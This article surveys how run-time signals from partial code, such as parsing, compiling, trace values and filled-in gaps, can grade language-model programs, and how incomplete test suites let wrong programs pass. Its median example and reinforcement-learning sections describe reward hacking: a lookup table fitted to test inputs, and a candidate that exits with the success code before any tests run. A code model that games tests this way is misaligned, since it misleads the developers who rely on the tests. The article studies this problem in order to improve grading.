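# Run-time results of unfinished code as a grading signal, and the gaming of incomplete test suites

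## Programs, tests and run-time signals: the background

Large language models can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language, called the task. Researchers usually grade each program, called a candidate, by running it on a test suite, which is a set of inputs with the expected result for each. A script runs the candidate on every input and compares its results with the expected ones. The candidate passes if all the results match and fails otherwise.

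A verdict of this kind comes late and carries little information. Two hundred lines with one mistake get the same mark as an empty file. A script can check earlier whether the text is a valid program, run a finished fragment to see if it crashes, or read the value of a variable halfway through a run. An intermediate execution signal is anything a grader observes by running part of a program or by looking inside a run before its final output. The fullest such signal is an execution trace, which records which lines ran and what values the variables took. Intermediate signals often take less computation than a full test run, and they arrive while a change of course is still possible. How much they show about the finished program is less clear, and it is harder to tell when the final tests are incomplete.

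### Tests and what decides them

Researchers used to grade generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, a program accepted as correct for the task. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against this because many programs do the same job as the reference but are written differently. In samples from Codex, their code-writing model, wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a text-overlap measure from machine translation, than programs that behaved exactly like the reference. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests.

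Every test needs a way to decide whether a result is right, which Barr, Harman and colleagues call a test oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define it as a function that takes what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The oracle may be an expected value that a person wrote down, a reference program that runs on the same input, or an assertion such as "the output is in ascending order". Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a leap-year function that returns false for 1900. A tester can call that result correct only if some source establishes that 1900 was not a leap year, and the verdict is no more trustworthy than that source. An oracle derived from the existing code accepts the code's current behavior, including its bugs. Agreement among several programs from the same model is weaker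 evidence of correctness than agreement with an independently developed program.

Barr and colleagues also define the two ways in which an oracle can err. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and D the oracle in use. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, G(a) ⇒ D(a). The same two errors exist for whole programs. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. (Part of the software-testing literature uses these words the other way round, because it judges the test and not the program: in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a true positive is a test that fails and ought to fail.)

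A false positive can occur without a faulty oracle. Even if every expected value in a test suite is right, a wrong program will pass if the suite has no input on which the program fails. A suite is incomplete if at least one wrong program passes it. Somewhat confusingly, Barr and colleagues' term for such a suite is "unsound". The problem arises in practice. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that nearly all models' scores fell when HumanEval was given more tests.

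Programming competitions handle the problem by showing contestants one or two worked examples, then running their submissions on tests they have not seen. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for this setting. The problems in its test set have on average 1.7 example tests in the problem statement, compared with 9.4 hidden tests and about 193 more that the researchers generated. Visible tests are those that appear in a model's input or that someone optimises the model against, while hidden tests are those that the grader withholds to check the result. By this definition, a test can be visible without appearing in the model's input, if its results are used to train the model.

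### Four programs that pass

A function should return the median of a list with an odd number of elements. The two tests in its suite check that [5, 2, 1, 3, 4] gives 3 and that [7] gives 7. A model produces four candidates.

| Program | Method | List in memory before the answer, first test | Result on [3, 2, 1], which is in no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts in ascending order, returns the middle element | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 2 (right) |
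| B | Makes a single bubble-sort pass, returns the middle element | [2, 1, 3, 4, 5] | 1 (wrong) |
| C | Looks the input up in a table with two entries | none | error |
| D | Sorts in descending order, returns the middle element | [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | 2 (right) |

A bubble-sort pass goes through the list once and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Sorting a list usually takes several passes. B makes only one, so it stops too early, but on the first test that pass happens to leave 3 in the middle. All four programs pass this test. A and D are correct, and B and C are false positives.

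B is an honest mistake. It uses a real but unfinished method of finding a median, which someone who had never seen the tests could have written. C has no method for finding a median and works only for the test inputs, which its author had to know. This is gaming, which means passing the tests without doing the task, such as by special-casing test inputs or altering the tests. The term describes what the program does and does not imply any motive in the model that wrote it.

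The two kinds of false positive need different remedies. A third test, [3, 2, 1], exposes B permanently. It exposes C only until the table gains a third row. A table can match a visible suite of any length, so every finite suite is incomplete when the possible inputs are unlimited. Hidden tests stop C because its table has no rows for them. Some programs are harder to classify. One that prints YES whatever the input may be a lazy guess or an exploit of weak tests. Li, Choi and colleagues guarded against such programs without having to decide which they were, by keeping only evaluation problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different correct outputs among them.

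### Signals short of a full pass

Parsing, which checks whether the text obeys the grammar of the language, takes the least computation and doesn't require running the program. Compiling takes slightly more and, in languages that check types in advance, also rules out many mismatches between parts of the program. Checking that the program runs without an error requires an input but no expected value, so it is possible even when nobody knows the right answer. Barr and colleagues class crashes among the "obvious" faults that an implicit oracle detects. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that such an oracle catches crashes and hangs but can miss silent errors of meaning. For example, a median function that always returns 0 passes all three checks.

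Each signal so far presupposes the one before it, but a check on an intermediate value fits less neatly into this order. It may need little computation, since the program can stop halfway, but somebody has to know what the value should be at that point. In the median example, checking that the list is in ascending order before the program picks its answer would expose B, which both tests miss. But it would also reject D, which is correct, and it could not be applied to C, which holds no list. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of training rewards for code, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend step-level signals only where the intermediate states can be reliably verified. They add that in code completion the target is often a fragment that does not run at all.

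The share of tests a program passes can be a misleading sign of partial progress. A function that returns the first element of the list passes the second test, on [7], but fails the first, so it scores one half. A function that sorts correctly but then picks the element one place past the middle returns 4 on the first test and crashes on the second, so it scores zero, although it is one character away from being correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that, for much the same reason, the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how close a program is to being correct.

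Passing all the visible tests shows only that a program gives the right answer on those inputs. Passing hidden tests shows the same for inputs that nobody has fitted the program to, so it is much better evidence about the remaining inputs, though not proof. This signal also takes the most effort to obtain, because someone has to write the extra tests and keep them secret. Running tests can be resource-intensive too. Masud and colleagues single out the repair of reported bugs in large code repositories, where running the tests takes enough resources that some systems use less demanding substitutes.

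Several training methods assign scores based on this order. *CodeRL* (2022) gives a program −1.0 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it stops with a run-time error, −0.3 if it fails a test and +1.0 if it passes them all. *RLPF* (2026) separates failures into no program, no compilation, no successful run and wrong output, and scores them from −0.05 to +0.10. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a total of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program also runs without errors and 0.6 if it also prints anything, even a single wrong number. The remaining 0.4 is for tests passed. The three scales rank outcomes in broadly the same order, but the gaps between scores differ widely.

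### Steering, choosing and rewarding

Developers of code-writing systems use these signals to steer a model while it works on a program, to choose among finished candidates, and to reward a model in training. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how code helps language models, divides the uses similarly. Steering usually means giving the model an error message or a failed result and letting it revise. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), for instance, one component reads a candidate and writes tests aimed at its weak points, and another repairs the code. A system can also run fragments before the program is complete. Neither method requires changing the model's parameters, so the benefit depends on how well the model can use the feedback.

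Choosing among candidates relies on a model giving different answers when asked repeatedly. Chen and colleagues measure the potential gain with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. They draw n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains only failures. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Reaching the second figure would require a selector that knows the grading tests, and the figure counts a problem as solved even if the only programs that pass are incorrect.

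AlphaCode had to choose without that knowledge. It generated up to millions of programs per problem and ran them on the example tests, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A second model generated more test inputs, without expected outputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a total of ten. This grouping uses execution without an oracle. It assumes that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

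In reinforcement learning from test results, the model writes programs, a script scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring programs more likely. The score is called an outcome reward if it is for the finished program and a process reward if it is for the steps towards it. The simplest outcome reward takes only a few lines of code. A function in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copies the candidate and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them with a limit of three seconds, and returns 1 if the test program exits with the success code and 0 otherwise. A comment in the code warns that it is only a teaching skeleton. The warning is needed because a candidate that ended the whole process with the success code before any test had run would also receive a 1.

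GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares programs within a group. In the experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues, the model writes 16 programs for each problem. Program i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage (rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a full pass and 0 otherwise, and a group consists of A, B, C and D, which all pass, and one program that fails. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the failure gets −2 and each of the others +0.5. The lookup table therefore gets the same advantage as the correct sort. If every program in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This sparsity is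 the main argument for rewarding intermediate results. Masud and colleagues regard execution as the most faithful reward for code generation, but name sparsity as its main challenge.

Choosing and rewarding both apply optimisation pressure, which is the strength with which a score selects candidates or trains a model. This pressure can make a pass weaker evidence that a program is correct. A single program written without sight of the tests could pass by coincidence, as B does, but only with luck. A search through a million programs has a million chances to find such a coincidence, and a model trained on the verdicts can learn to produce whatever passes, including programs like C. We therefore need evidence on when an early signal predicts that a finished program is correct, and on how well it still predicts this once a search or a training run optimises against it.

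## How unfinished code is run

An interpreter or compiler needs a complete program, but a model halfway through writing one has usually left a bracket open, a function without a body, or a call to a function it has not written yet. Developers can still get a result from unfinished code. They can wait until it happens to form a complete program, cut it back to a part that does, make up missing values, or fill the gaps so that it compiles.

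### Stopping where the text is already a program

Some languages have many natural stopping points. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, grows clause by clause:

```sql
SELECT name FROM staff      -- runs: every name
WHERE hired >= 2020         -- runs: fewer names
AND dept = 'Slaes'          -- runs: no rows
ORDER BY name
```

The first line is a complete query, and so are the first two lines and the first three. A grader can run each of them against the database. The third run returns nothing because the model has misspelt "Sales". Sorting cannot bring any rows back, so the grader has reason to intervene before the model writes the last line. Execution-guided decoding for SQL uses such results to steer a model.

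Notebooks and drawing programs can also be run at points before they are finished. A notebook divides a program into cells and keeps the values from each cell in memory, so a new cell can run without repeating the earlier work. In a drawing program, each command produces a partial drawing that a grader can compare with the target, and some training methods reward a model for these drawings.

A failure at one of these points does not always mean the code has a mistake. The text `SELECT dept, AVG(salary) FROM staff` is the start of a correct query for the average salary in each department, but the database system PostgreSQL rejects it until `GROUP BY dept` is added. A grader that rejected every failing prefix would reject this query too, so its designer has to know which early errors later text can fix.

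### Trimming to something that parses

A model writing Python is often several levels deep in nested blocks, where the text so far is not a program. A short procedure can usually cut it back to one:

```python
import ast

def trim(lines):
    while lines:
        text = "\n".join(lines)
        for attempt in (text, text + " pass"):
            try:
                ast.parse(attempt)
                return attempt
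            except SyntaxError:
                continue
        lines = lines[:-1]
    return ""
```

The procedure first tries to parse the lines as they stand. If that fails, it adds `pass`, a statement that does nothing, to the end and tries again. If that also fails, it drops the last line and starts over. EG-CFG, a method that shows a model run-time results while the model writes code, uses a similar procedure.

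Suppose a model is writing a median function that first checks whether the list has an odd number of elements, and has got this far:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    if len(xs) % 2 == 1:
        return xs[len(xs)
```

The open bracket makes both attempts fail, so the procedure drops the last line. The first attempt then fails again because the `if` has no body, but the second, `if len(xs) % 2 == 1: pass`, is valid. The remaining function sorts its input and returns nothing, so a test of its output would fail regardless of what the model was about to write. Its variables are more useful. On the input [5, 2, 1, 3, 4], the grader can see that `xs` has become [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

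A line can parse before it is finished. If the grader interrupts the model after `len(xs)` in `mid = len(xs) // 2`, the line still parses, but for a five-item list `mid` is 5 instead of 2. Waiting for the end of each line avoids this. The procedure can also discard correct code. In Python, a `try` block is invalid until an `except` or `finally` clause follows it, and adding `pass` doesn't supply one, so the procedure could drop thirty correct lines because they are inside an unfinished `try` block.

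### Supplying what is missing

Code that parses will still crash if it refers to a variable, function or library that isn't there. Souza and Pradel (2023), in *LExecutor*, had a neural model guess the missing values while the code was running. Take this fragment, in which neither name has a definition:

```python
if not has_min_size(all_data):
    raise RuntimeError("not enough data")
```

LExecutor first rewrites it so that every use of a value goes through a loader function. In simplified form, the first line becomes:

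```python
if not _c_(1, _n_(2, "has_min_size", lambda: has_min_size),
              _n_(3, "all_data", lambda: all_data)):
```

Here `_n_` reads a variable and `_c_` calls a function, and the numbers identify places in the code. The `lambda` delays the read so that the loader can catch the error if the variable doesn't exist. If the real value exists, the loader returns it. Otherwise, it passes the name and the surrounding code to the model, which picks one of 23 kinds of value, such as "positive integer" or "non-empty list". Each kind stands for one fixed value. A positive integer is always 1, a non-empty string is always "a", and a non-empty list always holds a single dummy object. In the example, `all_data` becomes a non-empty list and `has_min_size` becomes a function that returns True, so the run gets past the check.

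Souza and Pradel collected about 226,000 examples of values in use by running the test suites of five Python projects, and trained the model on 95% of them. On the rest, its first guess named the right kind of value 80.1% of the time. They then took 1,000 functions from five other projects, stripped of imports and surrounding code, and measured line coverage, the share of lines that ran without crashing. Coverage was 4.1% when the functions were run unchanged, 13.3% when random values filled the gaps, and 51.6% with LExecutor. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model's guesses rather than from supplying any value at all. LExecutor was much slower than the ordinary interpreter, averaging 179 milliseconds per line compared with 1.5.

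Later systems write the missing context as code and place it in front of the fragment. In the following example from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentExecutor*, the two assignments at the top are the added preamble (with the import they need), and the last three lines are the fragment:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace
value = "/static/"
self = SimpleNamespace()

if value is not None:
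    value = value.rstrip("/")
self._static_url_path = value
```

According to their papers, SelfPiCo (2024) replaced LExecutor's small model with a large language model that revises its guesses based on the results of the run, and Treefix (2025) uses a language model to write whole preambles and extend them in a branching tree, guided by the errors and the lines that have not yet run. Treefix can add only imports and variable assignments, and it calls the model a fixed number of times at each branch, even when further calls cannot improve the result.

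AgentExecutor uses three language-model agents that can run terminal commands. The first installs libraries and creates missing files. The second writes a preamble, runs the code, reads which lines did not execute, and tries again. After ten attempts without progress, it deletes the failed attempts from its history and continues from the last success. If some lines still have not run, the third agent writes a small program that recombines values from the best preambles. From a = 1, b = 2 and a = 3, b = 4, the program would also produce a = 1, b = 4 and a = 3, b = 2. Only about 14% of the fragments needed this step.

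The table shows how coverage has risen since 2023 on the same 1,000 functions and on 462 snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

| System | Year | Lines run, Stack Overflow | Lines run, functions | Functions run in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (code as it is) | – | 43.8% | 4.1% | 2% |
| LExecutor | 2023 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 35% |
| SelfPiCo | 2024 | 75% | 59% | 40% |
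| Treefix | 2025 | 79% | 79% | 68% |
| AgentExecutor | 2026 | 94% | 90% | 80% |

Only the last two rows can be compared directly. Chen and colleagues reran Treefix with GPT-5 mini, the model behind two of their own agents, but copied the figures for the older systems from the Treefix paper. Some of AgentExecutor's lead over SelfPiCo may therefore come from a better language model. Treefix and AgentExecutor also try many preambles and report the one that covers the most lines. In the last column, a function counts as run in full if its preambles together reach every line.

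AgentExecutor is faster and cheaper than Treefix but still slow. It took 222 seconds, 36 language-model calls and 5.5 US cents per function, and the functions averaged just under ten lines. Treefix took 1,124 seconds, 75 calls and 12.6 cents. AgentExecutor is therefore too slow for a grader that runs the code after every new line, though tolerable for someone studying one snippet. At 5.5 cents each, running a million fragments, roughly the scale of AlphaCode's search on a single problem, would cost about $55,000.

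### Sealing the gaps for a compiler

A compiler finds many errors without running anything, so it needs a complete text but no input values. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, exploit this for Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. In one of their examples, given here with other names, a model has written:

```rust
fn strip_header(entry: &mut String) -> String {
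    let head = &entry[..8];
    entry.drain(..8);
    let urgent = head.
```

The variable `head` is a view into the text of `entry`, and the third line changes that text. Rust forbids changing a value while a view of it is still in use, and the fourth line uses the view again. The mistake is already there, but a compiler would stop at the missing end of the function. A tool called a sealor therefore turns the fragment into a complete program:

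```rust
fn strip_header(entry: &mut String) -> String {
    let head = &entry[..8];
    entry.drain(..8);
    &head;
    hole_val()
}
```

The system keeps the finished lines, reduces the unfinished one to a bare use of `head`, adds a placeholder that the compiler accepts as a value of any type, and closes the function. The ordinary Rust compiler then reports the conflict. The system maps the positions in the error message back to the model's own text and restarts the model with that text and the message. In the example, the model repairs the function by making `head` a copy.

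The sealor's main guarantee concerns what such an error means. Let L be the set of programs that compile, c the text so far, S(c) its sealed form, and c∘w the text followed by some continuation w. The sealor is complete if

∃w. c∘w ∈ L ⇒ S(c) ∈ L.

If any continuation of the text would compile, the sealed form compiles. An error in the sealed form is therefore final, meaning that no continuation will compile and the model has to change something it has already written. The PostgreSQL error about the missing `GROUP BY` is not final in this sense. Soundness is the converse, S(c) ∈ L ⇒ ∃w. c∘w ∈ L, and means that the sealed form compiles only if some continuation would. These definitions have the same form as Barr and colleagues' definitions for test oracles, with "can still become a valid program" as the ground truth.

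Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues prioritized completeness because a false alarm makes the model discard good code, while a later check can still catch a missed dead end. They proved completeness for a small language that models the core of Rust, and proved soundness at the points where a statement has just ended. They checked both proofs with Lean, a proof assistant. For Rust itself, they give an informal argument for each language feature. The guarantee also covers only the verdict, not the error messages. They took steps to keep errors caused by the added code out of the messages, but have not proved that every message describes a real defect in the code the model wrote.

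Completeness delays some warnings. A call to an unknown function may be a mistake, or the model may define the function further down, so the sealor has to accept the call until the file is finished. The delay therefore varies widely. When the researchers replayed 961 faulty files, the median error was detected 3 lines after the location the compiler eventually reported, but the mean was 27.7 lines. Compiling only the finished file gave a median delay of 89 lines.

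In one study, seven language models translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small tools with recently changed libraries. Without feedback, 65.9% of outputs failed to compile on average. Feedback on finished files cut this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing cut it to 13.1%. Adding feedback during writing also produced the highest share of programs that passed the unit tests in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the other three, feedback on finished files alone did slightly to moderately better.

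Code that compiles can still fail its tests. With early feedback, every program that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the changed libraries compiled, but 13.3% failed their tests. When GPT 5.3 Codex translated from C, 1.8% of its translations failed to compile and 38.2% failed the tests.

### What coverage leaves out

Running the code should be a stricter check than compiling it, but that depends on the values it runs with. Line coverage measures only how much of the code ran, so a median function that returns the first element of its list has full coverage on any non-empty list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage need not bring a run closer to the code's real use, and one of their successes illustrates this. A Stack Overflow snippet opens a picture at a Windows file path, which does not exist on their Linux machine. AgentExecutor replaced PIL, the image library, with a stand-in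 whose `open` function accepts any path. Coverage was 100%, compared with zero for Treefix, although the real library was never used. It would be hard to tell from such a run whether the snippet processes images correctly.

Invented values can cause errors in correct code. In an example from Souza and Pradel, the random baseline supplied a tuple where the code expected a function, and the program crashed. LExecutor avoided that crash, but the only non-empty string it can supply is "a". A function that splits an email address at the @ sign and takes the second part would fail on that string.

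Invented values can also hide errors, which is worse for a grader. LExecutor supplies a value whenever a name has none, and it can't distinguish a name defined in another file from a misspelt one. If a model writes `reslt` for `result`, the ordinary interpreter stops with an error, while LExecutor fills in a plausible value and continues. The fixed values are also too simple to expose many faults. Program B from the median example makes only one bubble-sort pass, but it returns the right answer for LExecutor's non-empty list because that list has only one element. Program C, the lookup table, crashes because the list isn't in its table. The run therefore exposes only C, and even the crash is weak evidence, since correct programs also crash on invented values.

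Searching for high coverage makes this worse. Treefix and AgentExecutor search for values that keep the code running and report the most successful run, whereas a tester looks for inputs that make a wrong program fail. If a function crashes on nine inputs out of ten, these tools will tend to find the tenth. That is what a person needs to study an unfamiliar snippet, but a grader that took the successful run as a sign of quality would be favouring inputs that hide faults over inputs that expose them.

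### Comparing two versions on the same invented values

Invented values are more informative when two programs run on the same ones, because a difference in the results then has to come from the programs. Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2025), in *ChangeGuard*, use this to judge whether an edit changes what a function does. One of their examples is an edit to Scrapy, a web-scraping library, that its developers described as a simplification. With the names shortened, the old code was:

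```python
limit = self.default
if 'limit' in request.meta:
    limit = request.meta['limit']
```

The new code was:

```python
limit = request.meta.get('limit') or self.default
```

The two versions differ when a request sets the limit to 0. The old code uses 0, but the new code falls back on the general limit because Python's `or` treats 0 as false. The developers noticed and fixed this several days later. ChangeGuard detects the difference by running both versions side by side.

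ChangeGuard puts the old and new versions of a function in one program and removes their parameters, so it has to generate every input. When the old version reads a missing value, ChangeGuard generates one, stores it under the variable's full name, and gives the new version a separate copy so that the runs can't affect each other. It then compares the returned values, changes to the arguments, printed output, calls to outside functions, and exceptions. If it finds no difference, it tries again with new values, up to 300 times. The values are more varied than LExecutor's and include numbers and strings that appear in the code, so a function that checks for the string "new" will sometimes receive it.

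Exceptions are hard to interpret because an invented value may have caused them. In an earlier trial with LExecutor, Souza and Pradel compared 1,635 edits and could draw no conclusion about 1,055 of them for this reason. ChangeGuard counts an exception as real behavior only if the code raises it explicitly or an assertion fails. It ignores runs that end in any other exception. This removes many false alarms, but if an edit introduces a real division by zero, ChangeGuard also ignores the runs that crash because of it.

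The researchers labelled 224 edits by hand, 131 of which changed behavior. ChangeGuard reported a change in 118 edits and was right about 91 of them, a precision of 77.1%. It therefore caught 91 of the 131 real changes, a recall of 69.5%. Of the other 40, it wrongly passed 12 and gave no result for 28. The projects' own regression tests had a precision of 83.3% but a recall of only 7.6%, partly because they gave no result for 92 of the 131 real changes, for example when the old project would no longer build. Running a function in isolation avoids that problem.

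Most of ChangeGuard's false alarms, 21 out of 27, came from edits that moved, removed or altered a call to an outside function. ChangeGuard has no information about what such a function does, so it treats any difference in the calls as a difference in behavior. This limitation seems to matter more for code written by models. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tidy up functions without changing their behavior, ChangeGuard flagged 143 of the 258 edits. The researchers checked 30 of the flagged edits by hand and found that 16 did change behavior. The method is therefore better suited to picking out edits for a person to inspect than to rejecting them automatically.

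The comparison needs an old version of the code, but nobody has to know the right answer. It misses bugs that both versions share and reports deliberate bug fixes as changes. When a model writes a new program, there is no old version, and the nearest substitute is another candidate for the same task, as when AlphaCode groups candidates by their output. If two candidates give different answers to a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

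## What theory says about partial runs and incomplete tests

Program B from the median example passes its first test even though its list is still out of order when it picks the answer. Only a grader that checks the program's values as it runs can detect this. Software-testing researchers studied this situation long before language models wrote code, and their work gives some idea of when such checks are worthwhile.

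### From a fault to a wrong answer

A fault produces a wrong answer only if the run reaches it, it corrupts the program's state (the values of its variables), and the corruption propagates to the output. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate the probability of each event. B's fault is that it stops after one pass, and three inputs show how far such a fault can get:

| Input | List after B's pass | Sorted list | B's answer | How far the fault gets |
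|---|---|---|---|---|
| [7] | [7] | [7] | 7 (right) | The run reaches it, but the state is correct |
| [5, 2, 1, 3, 4] | [2, 1, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 3 (right) | It corrupts the state but not the answer |
| [3, 2, 1] | [2, 1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | 1 (wrong) | The corruption propagates to the answer |

Most inputs outside the suite would expose B. There are 120 ways to order the numbers 1 to 5, and one pass sorts the list completely for 16 of them. For another 20, it leaves the list out of order but with 3 in the middle, so the answer is still right. For the remaining 84, both the list and the answer are wrong. Checking the answer on one random ordering therefore exposes B 70% of the time, and checking the list exposes it 87% of the time. Checking only the answers on two random orderings would expose it 91% of the time. If test inputs with known answers are easy to get, adding one more helps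 about as much as looking inside the run. Looking inside is more useful when such inputs are scarce, or when the program is unfinished and has no answer to check.

Voas's method doesn't require anyone to know where the faults are. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller explain how a tool can test each line of a program in three steps. First, it counts how often random inputs reach the line. Next, it makes a small change to the line and counts how often this changes the program's state. In their example, the state changes in 345 of 1,000 executions, so the estimated probability is 0.345. Finally, it pauses the run after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the run continue, to estimate how often a changed value affects the output (propagation). If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3. If half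 of all inputs reach the line, a fault there would show up on roughly 0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3 of inputs, or about 5%. Lines with a low propagation estimate are natural places to check an intermediate value.

### Why corrupted values disappear

Researchers call it failed error propagation when a fault corrupts the state but the output is still right. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give an example that comes down to two lines:

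```python
x = 3 * x     # should be x = 2 + x
x = x % 4     # remainder after division by 4
```

If x starts at 5, the first line gives 15 instead of 7. Both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the error disappears. If x starts at 4, the first line gives 12 instead of 6, and the remainders are 0 and 2, so the error remains.

The error disappears because the second line maps different values to the same result. Clark and Hierons call this a collision, and propose a measure, Squeeziness, of how prone a piece of code is to collisions. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) gives the Squeeziness of a function with inputs I and outputs O as H(I) − H(O), where H is entropy, the amount of information in a value, measured in bits. If x is equally likely to be any of 16 consecutive numbers, it carries 4 bits. Its remainder after division by 4 carries 2 bits,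 so the line loses 2 bits.

The last step of a median program loses far more information, since it keeps only one element of the list. Of the 119 wrong orderings of the numbers 1 to 5, 23 have 3 in the middle, so a randomly scrambled list would still give the right median 19% of the time. B's single pass produces a wrong list for 104 input orderings, and the program still returns the right median for 20 of those, which is also 19%. In this case, one can estimate how often errors will disappear by looking only at the last step, without knowing what the fault is.

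Voas and Miller used a simpler measure, the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. They advise programmers to let a module with a high ratio return more of its internal state, even though hiding that state is normally good style. Clark and Hierons found that Squeeziness tracks the likelihood of collisions more closely than the ratio does.

Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, measured how often errors disappear in practice, which they call failed error propagation. It occurred in about one in ten of the 7,140,000 tests they ran on 30 programs. Two of their five measures of information loss had a rank correlation of nearly 0.95 with failed error propagation. But they had complete information about the programs, and a grader would have to estimate these measures from limited data.

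Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier estimates of the rate that range from 7.4% to 78%, mostly for artificial faults. They then studied 386 real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. For each bug, they generated inputs that reach the faulty lines and compared the variables of the faulty and repaired versions step by step. The fault had a visible effect in 139,010 of 258,372 runs of single methods. In the other 119,362, they found no difference in the internal state either, so they found no error that appeared inside a method and then disappeared.

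The result was different for artificial faults in methods from the same projects, where the error disappeared before leaving the method in 3.7% of runs. Errors disappeared more often in whole programs. In 60 of 528 runs (11.4%) of the Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript files, a real fault corrupted the program's state without changing the output file. All 60 runs involved 4 of the 22 bugs that the input files could trigger.

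This is partly because the repair changed a return statement or added an early exit in 35% of the methods, so there was no later code in which the error could disappear. The researchers also did not compare variables inside loops, where some errors may come and go. A collection of reported bugs probably favours faults with visible effects, because somebody had to notice them. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect too much from intermediate values in short functions, which make up much of the standard testing material for code-writing models. A good output check will usually catch whatever an internal check would catch on the same input. Internal checks are more useful in long programs, where an error has many steps in which to disappear.

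### False alarms from comparing states

All of these studies compare a faulty program with a repaired version of itself. A grader of model-written code usually has only somebody else's reference solution, which may use a different method. If program A is the reference, comparing states would reject program D, the correct descending sort, on every list with at least two different elements. Jahangirova and colleagues had the same problem with their artificial faults. They excluded mutations that change a program's internal values but never its behavior, because those differences do not indicate a fault.

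Comparing traces can fail even for two runs of the same program. Winter et al. (2023) point out that comparing a trace with a fault-free "golden run" can give spurious results if the program is non-deterministic, for example because its concurrent tasks finish in varying order.

A grader can reduce the false alarms by checking a property instead of exact values. The rule "the list is in ascending or descending order" accepts both A and D and still catches B. But it also rejects correct programs that find the median without sorting the list. Any check on an intermediate value assumes something about the method, while the task normally specifies only the result.

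### What a pass is worth after a search

Many different programs usually satisfy the same test suite. *Software Entropy* (2026) measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the set of implementations that pass. A better suite leaves a smaller set. The program a grader gets from that set depends on both the tests and what the model tends to write.

Suppose a model writes N candidates for a task. Let p be the share that are correct, a the chance that a correct candidate passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. On average, Npa correct candidates and N(1 − p)f wrong ones pass. The share of passing candidates that are correct, called the precision, is therefore

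pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The table gives the precision for several values of p and f, assuming that every correct program passes (a = 1):

| Share of candidates that are correct | f = 0.25 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 17% | 67% |

Passing a test suite is weaker evidence that a program is correct when fewer of the candidates are correct. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and one in twenty wrong ones. If one candidate in five is correct, 83% of those that pass are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, that share falls to 17%, and most of the programs that pass are false positives. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence on hard tasks, where searching through many candidates makes the most difference.

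The formula is easier to apply to partial signals when written as odds. The odds that a candidate is correct start at p : (1 − p), and a pass multiplies them by a/f. With a = 1 and f = 0.05, the factor is 20, which turns odds of 1 : 4 into 5 : 1. A further check multiplies the odds again, but its factor must be calculated only over the programs that have already passed. Checking that a program runs on the test inputs without crashing leaves the odds unchanged, a factor of 1, because every program that passed the tests has already done so.

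A check on an intermediate value can help identify correct programs even if it rejects some of them. Suppose that, among programs that passed the tests, it rejects half of the correct ones and 90% of the false positives. Passing the check then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.5/0.1, or 5, which raises odds of 1:1 to 5:1. Losing half of the correct programs may be acceptable in a search that can easily generate more candidates. As a reward in training, the same check would teach the model to avoid half of the correct methods.

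### Why resampling does not help

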